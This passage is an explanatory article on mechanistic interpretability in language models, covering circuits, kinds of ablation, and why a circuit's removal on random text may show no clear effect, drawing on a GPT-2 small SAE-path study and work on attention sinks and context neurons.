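# Context-dependent circuits in language models and how to read random-text ablations that show no clear effect

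## What is a circuit, and what does removing it from random text test?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a trained neural network produce its outputs. In language models, much of this work concerns circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim produces one behaviour, such as closing a bracket or choosing the right name to finish a sentence. Researchers usually find a circuit using curated prompts, written by hand or generated from templates to bring out the behaviour. They then check the claim by ablation, which means replacing the output of its components with zero, an average or a value from another input, and measuring what changes.

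One such check runs the ablation on random text, meaning passages sampled from a broad corpus without regard to the circuit. When the check shows no clear effect, the circuit may act only in certain contexts, the test may have been too weak to detect what the circuit does, or the researchers may have misinterpreted the circuit. Telling these explanations apart takes some knowledge of what the components are and what an ablation measures.

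### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token's position it maintains a vector, which is a long list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as a numerical code for the token. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the starting code and the outputs of all earlier layers. At the end, the model converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

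Attention heads and MLP layers both add to the stream. An attention head takes some of the information the stream holds at the current and earlier tokens and adds it at the current position, weighting each token by a set of attention weights that sum to one. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, made up of simple units called neurons) process each position separately. GPT-2 small, the model used in much of the research on circuits, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each.

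Because the residual stream is a sum, it is easy to remove a component by deleting its term or replacing it with another value. The effects are hard to confine, though, because every later component reads from the altered sum.

### SAE features

Heads and layers are large units, and each may do several jobs. Neurons are smaller, but many of them respond to several unrelated things. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, start from one proposed cause, superposition: a model may represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the vector space and letting the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to recover those directions. Given an activation vector $x$ from the language model, it computes

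$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i c_i f_i$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, $M$ and $b$ are learned parameters, each $f_i$ is a learned direction and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction of $x$. Training minimises $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha \sum_i |c_i|$. The squared term penalises a poor reconstruction. The other term penalises large values of $c_i$ and so pushes most of them to exactly zero, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two.

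Each direction $f_i$ is an SAE feature, and it is active on a token when $c_i$ is above zero. There are usually far more features than the vector has dimensions, as *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) notes, but only a few are active at once. One feature that Cunningham and colleagues examined is active on apostrophes. When they subtracted it from the residual stream, the logit for "s", the token expected after the apostrophe in "let's", fell the most. Features come from training the autoencoder, though, and its reconstruction is never perfect, so a circuit built from SAE features involves one more approximation than a circuit built from heads.

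### The indirect object task

The best-known circuit in a language model supplies the indirect object at the end of a sentence. After "When John and Mary went shopping, John handed a drink to", the right completion is "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small does this. Researchers still use the task as a test bed. For example, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) looks for signs of the model's errors in its SAE features.

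Wang and colleagues generated their curated prompts by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name ("Mary") minus the logit of the other name ("John"). Over 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the model ranked the correct name above the other in 99.3% of cases. The average probability of the correct name was only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to continuations that are neither name. The logit difference excludes those continuations, as well as the effect of any component that only makes names in general more likely.

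To find the circuit, they took one attention head at a time and replaced its output with the output it had on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. They let the replacement reach only selected later parts of the model, and recorded how far the logit difference fell. Starting from the output and working backwards, they arrived at 26 heads. Counted as pairs of a head and a token position, the circuit makes up 1.1% of the total. Its main path has three steps:

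- duplicate token heads, at the second "John", attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat;
- S-inhibition heads, at the last token, pick up this signal and steer later heads away from "John" (the S stands for subject);
- name mover heads, also at the last token, attend to the name that remains and raise its logit.

All of these roles refer to parts that every template has: two names, one of them repeated, and a gap at the end where a name belongs.

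### Kinds of ablation

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. For an SAE feature, this means subtracting $c_i f_i$ from the residual stream. Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another input, drawn at random.

The choice of replacement value affects the result. Zero has no special meaning for most components, and later layers may rely on a component's usual output as a constant. This is perhaps why Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation and used the mean instead. Mean ablation removes only what varies within the reference set. The indirect object prompts always repeat a name, so averaging over them would have preserved that information. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names.

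In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson separate two ways that replacing a component's output can do harm. The replacement deletes information that the model needed, and it may also insert a value that misleads later layers, which they call spoofing. To estimate the share of each, they searched for the constant replacement that raises the loss least. For the median component on the indirect object task, this constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Since the constant deletes just as much information, they attribute the extra damage from the other methods to spoofing. The measured effect of an ablation therefore depends on the replacement as well as the component, whether the prompts are random text or curated.

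### Measures

Random text has no pair of competing names, so the logit difference is usually not available there. Three other measures are common. The simplest is the change in the logits of individual tokens. Another is the change in loss, where the loss at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The last is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the whole output before and after:

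$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the intact model's probability for token $t$ and $Q(t)$ the ablated model's.

Changes in logits and in loss can be positive or negative, so they can cancel in an average. Suppose an ablation raises the logit of "the" by 0.2 at half of the sampled positions and lowers it by 0.2 at the other half. The average change is zero, although the logit changed at every position. KL divergence cannot cancel this way, because it is never negative and is zero only where the probabilities with and without the ablation are identical. However, it also registers a good deal of variation that a researcher may not care about, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*.

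### Necessity, faithfulness and specificity

Researchers use ablation to test three different claims about a circuit.

A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour depends on it. To test this, researchers remove the circuit on its own curated prompts and look for a drop in performance. Removing any sizeable part of a network does some harm, so they compare the result with that of ablating a matched control, a set of other components equal to the circuit in number, type and, ideally, layer. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) define necessity as the accuracy after the control ablation minus the accuracy after the circuit ablation, divided by the accuracy of the intact model. If a model scores 90% intact, 80% without the control components and 30% without the circuit, necessity is (80 − 30) / 90, or about 0.56.

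To test faithfulness, researchers instead keep the circuit, ablate everything else, and measure how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. For the indirect object circuit, the logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit retained 87% of it.

A circuit can pass one of these tests and fail the other. If either of two components is enough to produce a behaviour, a circuit containing only one of them preserves the behaviour when kept, but removing it changes nothing. For example, when Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads together, the logit difference dropped by only 5% because other heads then performed the same function.

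Specificity is the degree to which removing a circuit harms its own behaviour more than other behaviours. The tests above do not measure it. For example, Wang and colleagues found that the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small was the only MLP layer whose removal on its own spoiled performance on the indirect object task, so by that standard it is necessary. But Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, note that this layer strongly influences GPT-2's output whatever the task. Removing it would damage nearly every behaviour, so the damage to the indirect object task is little evidence that the layer is specific to that task.

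There are two ways to test for specificity. Li and Subramani keep the task fixed and vary the circuit. They compare the drop in accuracy on a task when they remove its own circuit with the average drop when they remove the circuits of other tasks. In their experiments, circuits made of whole heads and MLP layers mostly passed the necessity test but were not specific. A random-text ablation instead removes the same circuit throughout and varies the text. It is the broadest version of the test, because the passages cover whatever the corpus contains, but also the least controlled, because nobody has chosen them to exercise any particular behaviour.

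### In what sense random text is off-distribution

Random text typically comes from a source such as OpenWebText, a public imitation of the web pages on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. It is ordinary input for the model, and if anything the templated sentences about John and Mary are unusual. Researchers often call random text "off-distribution", but it is so only relative to the prompts on which they found the circuit, and even then not entirely, because a sampled passage may contain a repeated name by chance.

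The phrase can also describe the model's internal activations. Zhang and Nanda apply it to a method that adds random noise to the embeddings of key tokens. They suspect that the noise produces internal states unlike those that normally occur in the model, and that this breaks the model's mechanisms. For example, one duplicate token head helps with the task on clean prompts by attending from the second "John" to the first. With noise, most of that attention disappeared, and the head appeared harmful in the measurements. An ablation can cause a similar problem even on ordinary text, because the altered residual stream may be unlike those the model normally produces.

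Evidence from curated prompts does not by itself predict what happens on random text. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that such results hold only for the prompts used to obtain them. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that researchers typically analyse a circuit only on the prompt format in which they found it. Anyone who expects removing the circuit to have no effect on a market report, for example, is also assuming that the name mover heads do nothing there. The indirect object experiments don't test that assumption.

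### Two readings of "no clear effect"

"No clear effect" can mean that the average change in the output over all sampled positions can't be distinguished from noise or, in a stronger sense, that the output doesn't change at any position. *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream*, a study that removed chains of SAE features, reports that ablations on random OpenWebText passages had "basically random effects" (the weaker sense), although its author had hoped for "no effect whatsoever" (the stronger sense).

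Let $d_i$ be the change in some output at sampled position $i$, and $\bar{d}$ the average over $n$ positions. The weaker reading is that $\bar{d}$ is small compared with its standard error, which for independent samples is the standard deviation of the $d_i$ divided by $\sqrt{n}$. The stronger reading is that every $d_i$ is zero. If every $d_i$ is zero, the average is zero too, but an average near zero can also come from changes that cancel, from a large change at a handful of positions among thousands, or from a small steady shift that the sample is too short to reveal.

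Here, "null result" means only the weaker reading. Whether an ablation gives a null result depends on the sample size and the measure, so the same ablation can give a null result in the average logit change and a clearly positive KL divergence. Testing the stronger reading requires measuring the change at each position, and a single passage where the output changes refutes it.

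## What did the test on GPT-2 small's causal paths find?

The OpenWebText result mentioned above comes from *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream*, an informal study that David Udell posted online in July 2024. Besides the random-text ablation, he removed the same circuits on prompts chosen to suit them, removed other features for comparison, and tried keeping a circuit while deleting everything else. These tests gave conflicting results, so the study is useful for judging how much a null result on random text adds to other evidence.

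Udell started from an example of a circuit built from SAE features at the end of Cunningham and colleagues' paper. He wanted to know whether GPT-2 small is generally as easy to read as that example.

### Tracing the paths

He used SAEs that read GPT-2 small's residual stream at the start of each of its 12 layers. They come from Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024) and were trained on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText. Each SAE has 24,576 features, but on average only 12 are active per token in layer 0, the first layer, and 71 in layer 9, the most of any layer. A feature's name combines its layer and index, so 4.7780 is feature 7780 in layer 4.

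Udell then looked for a circuit in four steps:

1. Choose a prompt and run the model on it, looking at its prediction after the last token.
2. Set one feature to zero and record how much every feature in the next layer changes.
3. Repeat this for every feature in every layer.
4. Keep the largest changes as links, and discard any link that does not join up with another to form a longer path.

His code subtracts only the feature's own contribution from the residual stream, so the SAE's reconstruction error doesn't affect the result. Removing an inactive feature has no effect, because its contribution is zero. The code removes the feature at every token of the prompt, not just the last.

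Setting a feature to zero is a drastic change, and smaller changes might have had different effects. As a spot check, Udell multiplied feature 3.953 by a range of other factors and measured the response of feature 4.7780 in the next layer. The response was roughly linear, apart from one jump.

The prompt was "Copyright (C", which is three tokens for GPT-2 small. The model gave ")" a probability of 82.3% and every other token less than 1%. The search produced four graphs, which Udell interpreted by looking at the texts on which their features were most active and the tokens they promoted. He took one graph to be about being inside parentheses, two to be about words beginning with C, and one to be about acronyms. All of these are sensible things for a model to track at that point. None of the graphs went back as far as layer 0, and he suspected that attention heads in later layers had added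 the information.

The links in these graphs are simpler than those in the indirect object circuit, where heads do different jobs and pass on the results. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes data on individual SAE features, lists the ten tokens that each feature promotes most. Features 3.953 and 4.7780 share eight of the ten, including "ancel", "argo" and "overed" (the ends of "Cancel", "Cargo" and "Covered"). The path probably follows one piece of information through successive layers, which is expected because information in the residual stream persists unless a later layer cancels it. Udell similarly compared the stream to a working memory that holds the model's current guesses about the next token.

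The ends of the paths are harder to interpret. Udell noted that one of the C-words graphs and the acronyms graph push the same two layer 11 features in opposite directions, which would make sense if the two guesses compete. But Neuronpedia's automatically generated description of one of these features, 11.667, is "numerical statistics and percentages", which has no obvious connection with either guess. The feature is active on 1.8% of tokens, and Bloom warns that features active on more than about 1% of tokens generally seem uninterpretable.

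### Removing the paths on new prompts

To test his interpretations, Udell wrote a new prompt to suit each graph and removed the whole path at once. As a control for each path, he removed the same number of features from the same layers, using feature 0 in each layer. The results for the token most favoured on each prompt were as follows, with changes in percentage points.

| Graph | Layers | End of the prompt | Token and its probability | Change without the path | Change without the control |
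|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parentheses | 3–7 | "begins with ( and ends with" | ")", 42.2% | −42.2 | −3.0 |
| C-words, first graph | 3–9 | "a new report from C" | "NET", 14.9% | −14.9 | −14.8 |
| C-words, second graph | 1–10 | "a new report from C" | "NET", 14.9% | −14.9 | −14.9 |
| Acronyms | 4–10 | "Foreign Direct Investment (F" | "DI", 99.9% | −80.7 | −1.5 |

The test supported the parentheses path. The prompt was a sentence about the programming language Lisp and had little in common with "Copyright (C" apart from the open bracket. Without the path, the probability of ")" fell to about zero, as did those of the next two candidates, a closing bracket followed by a full stop and one followed by a comma. The opening bracket "(" gained most, rising from 1.7% to about 34%. The model still predicted a bracket, though the wrong one, so the ablation had not simply broken its output. In the control,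 ")" kept most of its probability.

For the acronyms path, too, the control did far less damage than removing the path. Without the path, the model mostly stopped completing "FDI" and instead favoured endings that turn the F into an ordinary word, such as "irms" for "Firms". This fits Udell's interpretation closely. However, the control's effect was larger than its 1.5-point drop in probability suggests, because near 100% a small drop in probability means a large drop in the odds. The odds in favour of "DI" fell from about 1,000 to 1 (a probability of 99.9%) to about 60 to 1 in the control, and to about 1 to 4 without the path.

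The results for "NET", which would complete the name of the technology news site CNET, are not evidence for either C-words graph, because removing an arbitrary feature from each layer reduced the probability of "NET" as much as removing the path did. One reader of the post suggested reporting each fall as a share of the starting probability. On that scale, removing the parentheses path lowered its token's probability by 100%, and removing the acronyms path lowered its token's probability by 81%. The control for the first C-words graph lowered the probability of "NET" by 99%.

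In Udell's results, the two C-words graphs differ in how the other tokens changed. When he removed the first path, the model behaved as though "C" were already a complete word. A full stop gained 29.2 points and a comma 6.1, while the ending "iti" (as in "Citi") lost all of its 10.4 points. In the control, "iti" lost only 1.9 points, and the tokens that gained were mostly other ways to continue from the C, such as "FO" and "ough". So removing the path had an effect that the control did not, and that effect is roughly what the interpretation predicts.

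The evidence for the second graph is weaker. Ablating its control lowered the probability of "iti" by 6.2 points, compared with 4.9 for ablating the path, and in both cases the probability went mostly to other continuations of the C. The endings that became less likely after the path ablation were mostly in capitals, such as "NET", "IO" and "TV", and those that became more likely were in lower case, such as "ri" and "uy". After the control ablation, endings of both kinds became more likely. This path may therefore have more to do with capital letters than with C-words, but the pattern was noticed after the fact in a single prompt and would need testing on others.

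Each comparison also depends on a single control, and there is no particular reason to think feature 0 is typical. Most features are inactive on any short prompt, and removing them would change nothing, so an arbitrary control could easily be too weak. Since all four controls changed the output, at least one feature 0 must have been active in each prompt, but Udell did not report which. The two controls for the C-words graphs are not independent, because he ran them on the same prompt and the larger one contains every feature in the smaller. A single atypical feature could therefore account for both results. To find out whether a loss of 14.8 points is typical, he would have needed many controls, preferably using features that were active on the prompt.

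### Keeping only the path

Udell also tested faithfulness by removing every SAE feature except those on the path, and the output was a mess. He concluded that the strongest form of his hypothesis, that the graphs are circuits in their own right, must be false.

This version of the test was very demanding because a path has only about one feature per layer, while several dozen are normally active at once in the middle layers. Setting the rest to zero also deletes the information the model has computed about the other words in the prompt. Wang and colleagues used a less demanding test on the indirect object circuit, since their mean ablation still gave later layers something close to their usual input. Udell attributed the failure to activations too far outside the model's normal range. His result shows that a path is not sufficient by itself. The new prompts tested whether a path contributes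 to the prediction alongside the rest of the model, which his result leaves open.

### The test on random text

The original post covered the random-text ablation in a few lines. In reply to a reader who asked for more, Udell said he had sampled hundreds of short snippets from OpenWebText, removed the features, and averaged the changes in the logits over all the snippets. He saw no real signal in the averages, "just a layer of noise". He called it a quick test that fit in his GPU's memory, and said that much more could be done. He gave no figures and reported no control.

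Udell thought the result fitted the idea that circuits are active only in certain contexts. If the parentheses path matters only inside parentheses, removing it should not consistently change the model's output on randomly chosen text. He was still disappointed that the output changed at all.

The reader who had asked was more interested in the noise, and interpreted it as interference between features whose directions overlap. Removing a feature would then have some apparently random effect even in contexts where the feature does not apply, and almost everything in the model would depend a little on almost everything else. The reader added that if a safety procedure removed many unwanted circuits, the noise might build up with each removal, and the model might need further training on ordinary text to recover.

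These two interpretations are compatible, since Udell's explains why there was no consistent effect and the reader's explains why there was any effect at all. But the experiment gives little support to either. A context-dependent circuit would produce a flat average, but so would a test that rarely touched the circuit. On Neuronpedia, feature 4.7780 is active on 0.048% of OpenWebText tokens, or about one in 2,000, so it might be active on only a handful of tokens in a few hundred short snippets. A wrongly interpreted path could also have given this result, and the experiment doesn't rule out that the control features would have too. The interference in the reader's explanation can't come from a strictly inactive feature, because this kind of ablation then leaves the residual stream unchanged. So some feature on the path must have been active somewhere in any snippet where the output changed.

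The random-text test therefore does little to change the conclusions from the new prompts. It gives no reason to abandon the interpretation of the parentheses path, which had strong support, and it can't make up for how little support there was for the interpretation of the second C-words graph.

### The 2025 follow-up

In July 2025, Udell and collaborators published a follow-up, aiming to explain fully how GPT-2 small arrives at a prediction. They estimated each feature's contribution from a gradient, as $f \cdot \partial L / \partial f$, which is faster than removing features one at a time. Here $f$ is the feature's activation, $L$ is the loss, and the derivative is the rate at which the loss changes with the activation. A similar calculation estimates how much each feature contributes through a later one.

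On "Copyright (C", the new method found at least one of the paths from 2024, a path for C-words. This is some evidence that the path was not a by-product of the original search, although both methods used the same SAEs.

The attempt at a full explanation failed. The team took five prompts and looked at the feature that contributed most to each prediction. That feature matched the model's top choice in only two cases: a closing-bracket feature for "Copyright (C" and a "question" feature for "To be or not to be, that is the". For "The biggest name in basketball is Michael", where the model gave "Jordan" a probability of 81%, the top feature promoted various surnames that go with Michael. Even in the two successful cases, the features further back did not help explain the prediction. Of the three that most affected the closing-bracket feature, two had no clear meaning and the third was about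 casual exclamations. The same exclamations feature also affected the "question" feature.

The team concluded that features learned separately at each layer can't be linked to form a full explanation. They thought the cross-layer transcoder was a better candidate. This is a related tool in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of many later ones. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes training such transcoders on GPT-2 small.

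This negative result is about explaining where the information in a path comes from. The team stood by the earlier finding about what happens when a path is removed, writing that removing a path with a clear interpretation has sensible effects on the logits. In a footnote, they conceded that the 2024 validation had not been done at a suitable scale, and added that the results of ablating over a large part of a dataset "do clean up at scale".

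The footnote gives no figures, and "clean up" could mean two things. With more text, the average might have settled on the tokens that the interpretation predicts, such as closing brackets for the parentheses path. In that case, the circuit has a detectable effect on ordinary text and the 2024 test was too small to find it. Or the noise might have averaged away and left nothing, which would show only that any average effect is very small. Readers can't tell which of these the team found without the sample size, the effect size and a control.

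## Why would a circuit act in some contexts and not in others?

Udell explained his flat averages by saying that a circuit such as the parentheses path is active only in certain contexts. This is plausible because many transformer components add little or nothing to the residual stream unless the text meets some condition, which can be as narrow as a particular pair of words or as broad as the language of the whole passage.

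### Thresholds

In the SAE formula $c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b)$, a feature is active only when $m_i \cdot x$ is greater than $-b_i$, where $m_i$ is the feature's row of the matrix $M$. A negative bias therefore works as a threshold, and a weak trace of the feature's pattern has no effect on its output. With a bias of −3, the feature outputs zero when $m_i \cdot x$ is 2.9 and 0.5 when it is 3.5.

Neurons in MLP layers follow a similar rule, but GPT-2 uses a smoothed form of ReLU, so a neuron just below its threshold outputs a small negative number instead of zero. A threshold lets a neuron respond to a combination of words without responding to either word alone. Suppose "social" and "security" each add 2 to a neuron's input and the bias is −3. Either word alone gives a total of −1, which is below the threshold of zero, but both together give 1, which activates the neuron.

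In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found neurons in the Pythia family of open models that were active on "social security" but mostly not on phrases containing only one of the two words. They reasoned that early layers have to recognise very many such phrases with few neurons, which should require large input weights and large negative biases. They measured both in every layer, and the early layers stood out as predicted. This pattern fits the idea that many neurons stay inactive until several conditions hold at once, but it is indirect evidence because the weights and biases alone don't show what each threshold does.

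### Attention and the resting position

An attention head can't fall silent in the same way, because its attention weights always sum to one. At the current token the head computes a query vector $q$. For each token $j$ up to that point it computes a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. The score of token $j$ measures how well its key matches the query, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

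$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors, and a final matrix converts the output to the size of the residual stream. The attention weights must sum to 1 even if no token matches the query, and in many heads the attention then goes to the first token of the text. Researchers call a token that collects attention this way an attention sink.

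For example, suppose the first token has a score of 8 and 50 other tokens have a score of 0. The first token contributes $e^8 \approx 2{,}981$ to the sum and each of the others contributes 1, so the first token gets 2,981 / 3,031, or 98% of the attention. If one of the 50 is a match and has a score of 12 instead, it contributes $e^{12} \approx 162{,}755$ and gets 98% of the attention, leaving the first token with less than 2%. With a score of 8 the matching token would get about half, and with a score of 4 under 2%. The head has no explicit threshold, but the exponentials make it behave much as if it had one, and the first token's score sets the level a match has to reach.

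A head that puts most of its attention on the first token is inactive only if that token's value vector is small. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) reports that in heads with an attention sink, the sink's value vector is generally much smaller than those of other tokens. In the example, the 98% of attention on the first token would then add almost nothing to the head's output, and the other 2% is spread over 50 tokens.

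In principle, a head could also produce a zero output by spreading its attention over tokens whose values cancel. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes an experiment in which a single head had to output zero for flagged tokens and reproduce its input for the rest. In all the runs tested, training produced a sink rather than cancellation.

Some tasks can't be solved without a sink. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) analyzes a task in which a head must output the average of the preceding tokens' vectors when a trigger token appears, and zero everywhere else. Any one-layer model that does this almost perfectly must put nearly all its attention on the first token wherever there is no trigger. If it attended to ordinary tokens there, their value vectors would have to be close to zero to keep the output at zero. But the head uses those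 same value vectors to compute the average when the trigger appears, so they must carry the tokens' contents. The first token's value vector can be close to zero because in this task that token has no contents to include in the average.

Ran-Milo also shows that the resting position arises because softmax weights must sum to one, since a head that uses ReLU instead can do the same task without one. For models with several layers, the proof guarantees only that at least one layer rests at some position without a trigger. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) proves a related result, under certain conditions on the embeddings, for heads that either copy an earlier token or output nothing. Both proofs concern idealised tasks, but they give a reason to expect resting in any softmax head whose role applies only some of the time.

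### Heads that are active on one kind of text

Guo and colleagues call a head dormant where it contributes very little to the residual stream, which corresponds to "inactive" here. They first studied the switch between active and dormant in a one-layer transformer trained on artificial text. Each character in the text was usually drawn with fixed probabilities that depended on the character before it. But after three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the next character was a copy of the one before the trigger. The trained head attended to the preceding character at the triggers and to the first token everywhere else.

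One proposed explanation for why an attention head acts only in some contexts is that two tendencies reinforce each other in training. Where the model can already predict the next token without the head, anything the head adds makes the prediction worse, so training moves the head's attention to whichever token has the smallest value vector. The more attention that token receives, the more training shrinks its value vector.

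Guo and colleagues then looked for the same behaviour in Llama 2-7B, a much larger model trained on ordinary text. One head in layer 16 attended mainly to the first token on prose from Wikipedia, and to a variety of tokens on code from GitHub. Setting its output to zero raised the loss considerably on the code and hardly at all on the prose. A random-text ablation of this head could therefore show a clear effect or none, depending on how much code the corpus contains. Guo and colleagues chose this head because its condition was easy to state, and they note that many others also switch with context but may follow subtler rules. Ran-Milo describes another simple case that Barbero and colleagues found in Gemma 7B, where a head responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends mainly to the first token.

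Attention to the first token is an imperfect sign of inactivity, though. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared 12 measures for identifying inactive heads in 14 models. For each input, they zeroed the heads that a measure identified as inactive, and they recorded accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. The best measure for most models was the average size of a head's output relative to other heads in its layer. While keeping accuracy within 1% of the original, they could zero an average of 4.6% of heads using first-token attention and 12.2% using the best other measure for each model. In OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct, the figures were 1.5% and 19.5%.

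So some heads that appear inactive because they attend mostly to the first token still contribute something. Other heads contribute little even though they attend elsewhere, and one way this may happen is that a head divides its attention among several tokens with small value vectors. The percentages are a rough guide, because removing a head could change many of a model's predictions without changing its answers to multiple-choice questions.

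An inactive head may also put its attention somewhere other than the first token. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that punctuation marks can act as local sinks. Some newer models have a learned parameter that absorbs spare attention, though in one of them, DeepSeek-V4, the first token can still receive a substantial share. A researcher who checks only one of these places would therefore count some inactive heads as active.

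### Neurons that signal the context

The language or subject of a passage can also switch components on and off. Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons in Pythia that were active almost only in one context, such as French text, US patent documents or code in the programming language Go. Many programming languages use the word "return", but one neuron was active on it only in Go code.

Setting such a neuron to zero raised the loss in its own context and left other contexts nearly unaffected. Ablating one neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average in the model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in the model with 6.9 billion. In a large model, the effect of ablating even a correctly identified context neuron may therefore be hard to see in its own context, and harder still on mixed text.

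In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) showed how a context neuron can control other neurons. They studied a neuron in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model that is active on German text. To ablate it, they fixed its output at its average on English text, which raised the loss on German text by more than 10%. The ablation more than doubled the loss on 189 German trigrams (three-token sequences) that they selected because predicting them depended strongly on the neuron.

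A neuron can affect the output directly, by raising or lowering logits, or indirectly, by changing what later layers compute. Quirke and colleagues measured the direct effect by ablating the German neuron while holding all later layers at the outputs they had in the intact model. On the trigrams, most of the increase in loss came through the later layers. Those layers contain neurons that recognise the beginning of a common German sequence and promote its ending, but only when the German neuron is active. These neurons could be combining two required inputs in the same way as for "social security", except that one of the inputs is now a property of the whole passage.

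Quirke and colleagues suspect that this arrangement reduces interference, because a neuron that recognises fragments of German words might otherwise respond to similar fragments in English. They selected trigrams that depend on the German neuron, so their result doesn't show how common the arrangement is. The arrangement also isn't the only way to predict these trigrams, since early in training the model predicted them well without the neuron and only gradually came to depend on it.

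If a circuit includes neurons like these, the words it recognises may appear in random text without activating it. This is more likely with short samples, because they can leave out the part of the passage that establishes the context.

### Induction heads and the choice between contexts

Induction heads depend on repetition. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by two properties, which they test on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and it raises that token's logit. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it promotes "sat".

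This takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about that token forward, so the position of "sat" also carries information about "cat". At the second "cat", the induction head's query matches this information, and the head attends to "sat" and copies it. If the current token has not occurred before, there is nothing for the query to match. But the rule works for any two tokens, and ordinary text often repeats words and names, so matches are common and removing induction heads can have a clear effect on such text.

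Matching the current token is not always enough to predict the next one. If a text mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco, then returns to the Alamo and breaks off after "San", both "Antonio" and "Francisco" have followed "San" earlier, and only the wider context favours "Antonio". Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, found that some later induction heads in the Qwen2.5 models choose the right successor in such cases. An early induction head they examined divided its attention about equally between the two successors.

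To find out how the later heads do this, they built sequences in which the same few tokens appear in different fixed orders. For example, one block might run b, c, a and another c, b, a, so the right successor of c depends on the block. They then looked for heads whose outputs indicated whether a block was of the same type as the previous one, and called these context-matching heads. When they ablated one such head in layer 13 of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, an induction head in layer 14 still attended mostly to successors of the current token, but it lost almost all its ability to pick successors from the right kind of block (chance is 33%).

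Ablating all the strongest context-matching heads together also sharply reduced the model's prediction accuracy, while ablating equal numbers of other heads chosen at random reduced it much less. The layer 13 head experiment shows that a component can matter for one part of another component's role and hardly at all for the rest. If each repeated token in a text has had only one successor, there is no choice between successors to make, so removing a context-matching head might have little effect even though induction heads are active throughout.

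*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) describes a circuit whose activity depends on the whole prompt. The prompts list sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" after each pleasant sentence and "bar" after each unpleasant one, and end with an unlabeled sentence. Heads in the upper layers attend to the labels of similar sentences and copy them. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, these heads work well only if some label has already appeared twice. The model gives the right label about 20% of the time with one example of each kind, and 96% of the time with six of each.

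A signal in the residual stream indicates whether any label has repeated, and it affects the resting score. When Gao and Gao added this signal to prompts without a repeated label, the first position's score fell by 1.75 to 3.65 relative to the matching labels' score in three heads they examined. In the earlier example, a token with a score of 6 would receive 12% of the attention against a resting score of 8. If the resting score fell by 3.65, it would receive 76%. One of the three heads put 91% of its attention on the first position when no label repeated and 21% when labels did.

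The source of the signal is only partly known. Ablating 16 heads that detect repeated tokens removed about half of the difference between prompts with and without repeated labels. The control is also stronger in some models than in others. When no label repeated, Llama-3.2-3B still produced one of the labels on 67% of prompts, compared with 10% for Qwen3. Where the control is strong, such a circuit would be mostly inactive on random text, which rarely contains a list of labelled examples.

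### Components with several jobs

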